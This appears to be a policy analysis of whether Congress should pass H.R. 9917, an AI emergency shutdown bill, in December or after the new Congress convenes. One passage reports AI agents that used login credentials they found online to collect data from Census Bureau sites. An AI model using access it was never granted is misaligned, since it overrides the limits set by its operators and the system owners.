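If the House passed H.R. 9917 as a standalone bill, it would normally go to the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which Rand Paul chairs, because it amends the Homeland Security Act. Paul blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September, although that bill gave the government no role in operating the switch. He is unlikely to prefer H.R. 9917, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a switch to be used.

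Senate leaders could bypass Paul's committee, but he could still refuse the unanimous consent needed for a quick vote. Ending debate without that consent takes 60 votes and usually several days. Majority Leader John Thune would have to decide that the bill was worth that much floor time.

### Republican leaders and President Trump

Republican leaders' known views on AI regulation do not suggest they would hurry to pass Lieu's bill. Johnson has said that AI companies can police themselves, and Steve Scalise, who controls the House schedule as majority leader, wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Thune does not oppose all AI legislation, since he has worked with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a different AI bill, but he prefers that bill to Lieu's.

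Some Republicans have wanted the House to move faster. Jay Obernolte asked party leaders to set up a special committee to draft AI legislation, according to a September article excerpted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The election may have made some Republicans more cautious. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) linked the result to a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the following days. Investors also questioned how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). The election therefore explains only part of the sell-off, but opponents of regulation can still cite the losses when arguing against new rules.

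Trump has generally opposed new restrictions on AI. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. But Trump's promise to become "Mr. Veto" was about a Congress controlled by Democrats. If Johnson and Thune passed a kill switch bill in December, Trump could veto it only by rejecting a bill from his own party's leaders.

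He might also like that the bill would give new powers to his Secretary of Homeland Security and leave his Commerce Department free to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. The more likely objections are that the bill burdens American companies and that the words "kill switch" make foreign customers nervous. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats in July to push back on such talk.

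In November Trump sounded more open to limits on AI. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Lieu could use that phrase to promote his bill.

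But Trump's remark is weak evidence that he would sign this bill. He gave no details, and an understanding with China need not involve any new American law. He could want both countries to avoid certain dangerous uses of AI and still oppose a rule that applies to American companies. The remark does make it harder for him to argue that AI needs no guardrails at all.

### Lieu's case for acting now

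Since his August interview with CNBC, Lieu has gained more examples to support his call for quick action. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, they used login credentials they had found online to collect data from the Census Bureau, according to an article excerpt from Lieu's office. OpenAI said none of the incidents were breaches, and the agencies said the agents had not reached any nonpublic data.

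In October, OpenAI halted some internal work on an unreleased model because early testing suggested that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, according to another article excerpt from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This supports Lieu's view that the danger is growing, but it also shows that a company stopped work before an incident and without being ordered to. The bill might not have applied, because the model was unreleased and the warning came from a test.

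A delay of several months would therefore matter most if a company refused to stop a system that was already causing harm. The government would then have to rely again on an export control or an informal request. Such a refusal is not very likely, but it could be extremely damaging, and the bill's emergency power would apparently be available as soon as the president signed it. This possibility is a better reason to hurry than most of the incidents Lieu has cited.

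There is also a political case for passing the bill in December. Democrats will write the House's AI bills from January, so some Republicans might prefer to pass a short one while they can still change it. Lieu's warning to the industry that it will face regulation either way fits this argument. But from January Republicans will still have enough senators to block most bills, and Trump will still have his veto, so a Republican who dislikes Lieu's bill can reasonably expect to stop the next one too.

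The main argument for waiting is that a Democratic committee could improve the bill by holding hearings, questioning AI companies and fixing the definitions before a vote. In October, an article excerpted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described critics who saw kill switch proposals as "more political theater than workable policy" and warned of technical problems and unresolved questions of liability. A hurried vote in December would do little to address these objections.

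Lieu would lose very little if the bill failed in December, since he can introduce it again within days. The attempt might even help him if a few more Republicans signed on, because he will need Republican votes in the Senate in either Congress. He would lose more if he had to accept a bad trade to pass the bill, such as a ban on state AI laws, but his refusal to accept a federal ceiling suggests he would not make that trade.

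### What starting again would take

If H.R. 9917 lapses on 3 January, Lieu can introduce the same text or an improved version in the new Congress. The new bill would start with no cosponsors, so Moran, Luna and the ten Democrats would have to sign on again. House committees usually need several weeks in January to choose members and adopt rules, so a markup before February is unlikely.

The new bill would probably go to the Homeland Security Committee again. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, is the obvious candidate for chair. He had not cosponsored the bill as of 23 October, though that does not mean he opposes it. His concern about staff losses at CISA could lead him to ask for more money and people before giving the agency new duties. Lieu would have to persuade him and compete with the testing and liability bills that other Democrats are preparing.

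With the leadership's support, a Democratic House could pass the bill by a simple majority, without Republican votes. The Senate would be harder. Democrats will choose the committee chairs there too, so Paul will lose control of the committee's agenda, but he will keep his right to object. If opponents wanted to block the bill, Lieu's allies would need 60 votes to end debate.

Smith thinks the midterms could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto either, and an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The Take It Down Act became law less than five months after the first attempt to pass it failed, but it had Trump's support from the start of his term. Lieu will have to win Trump's support or find enough Republicans willing to vote against him.
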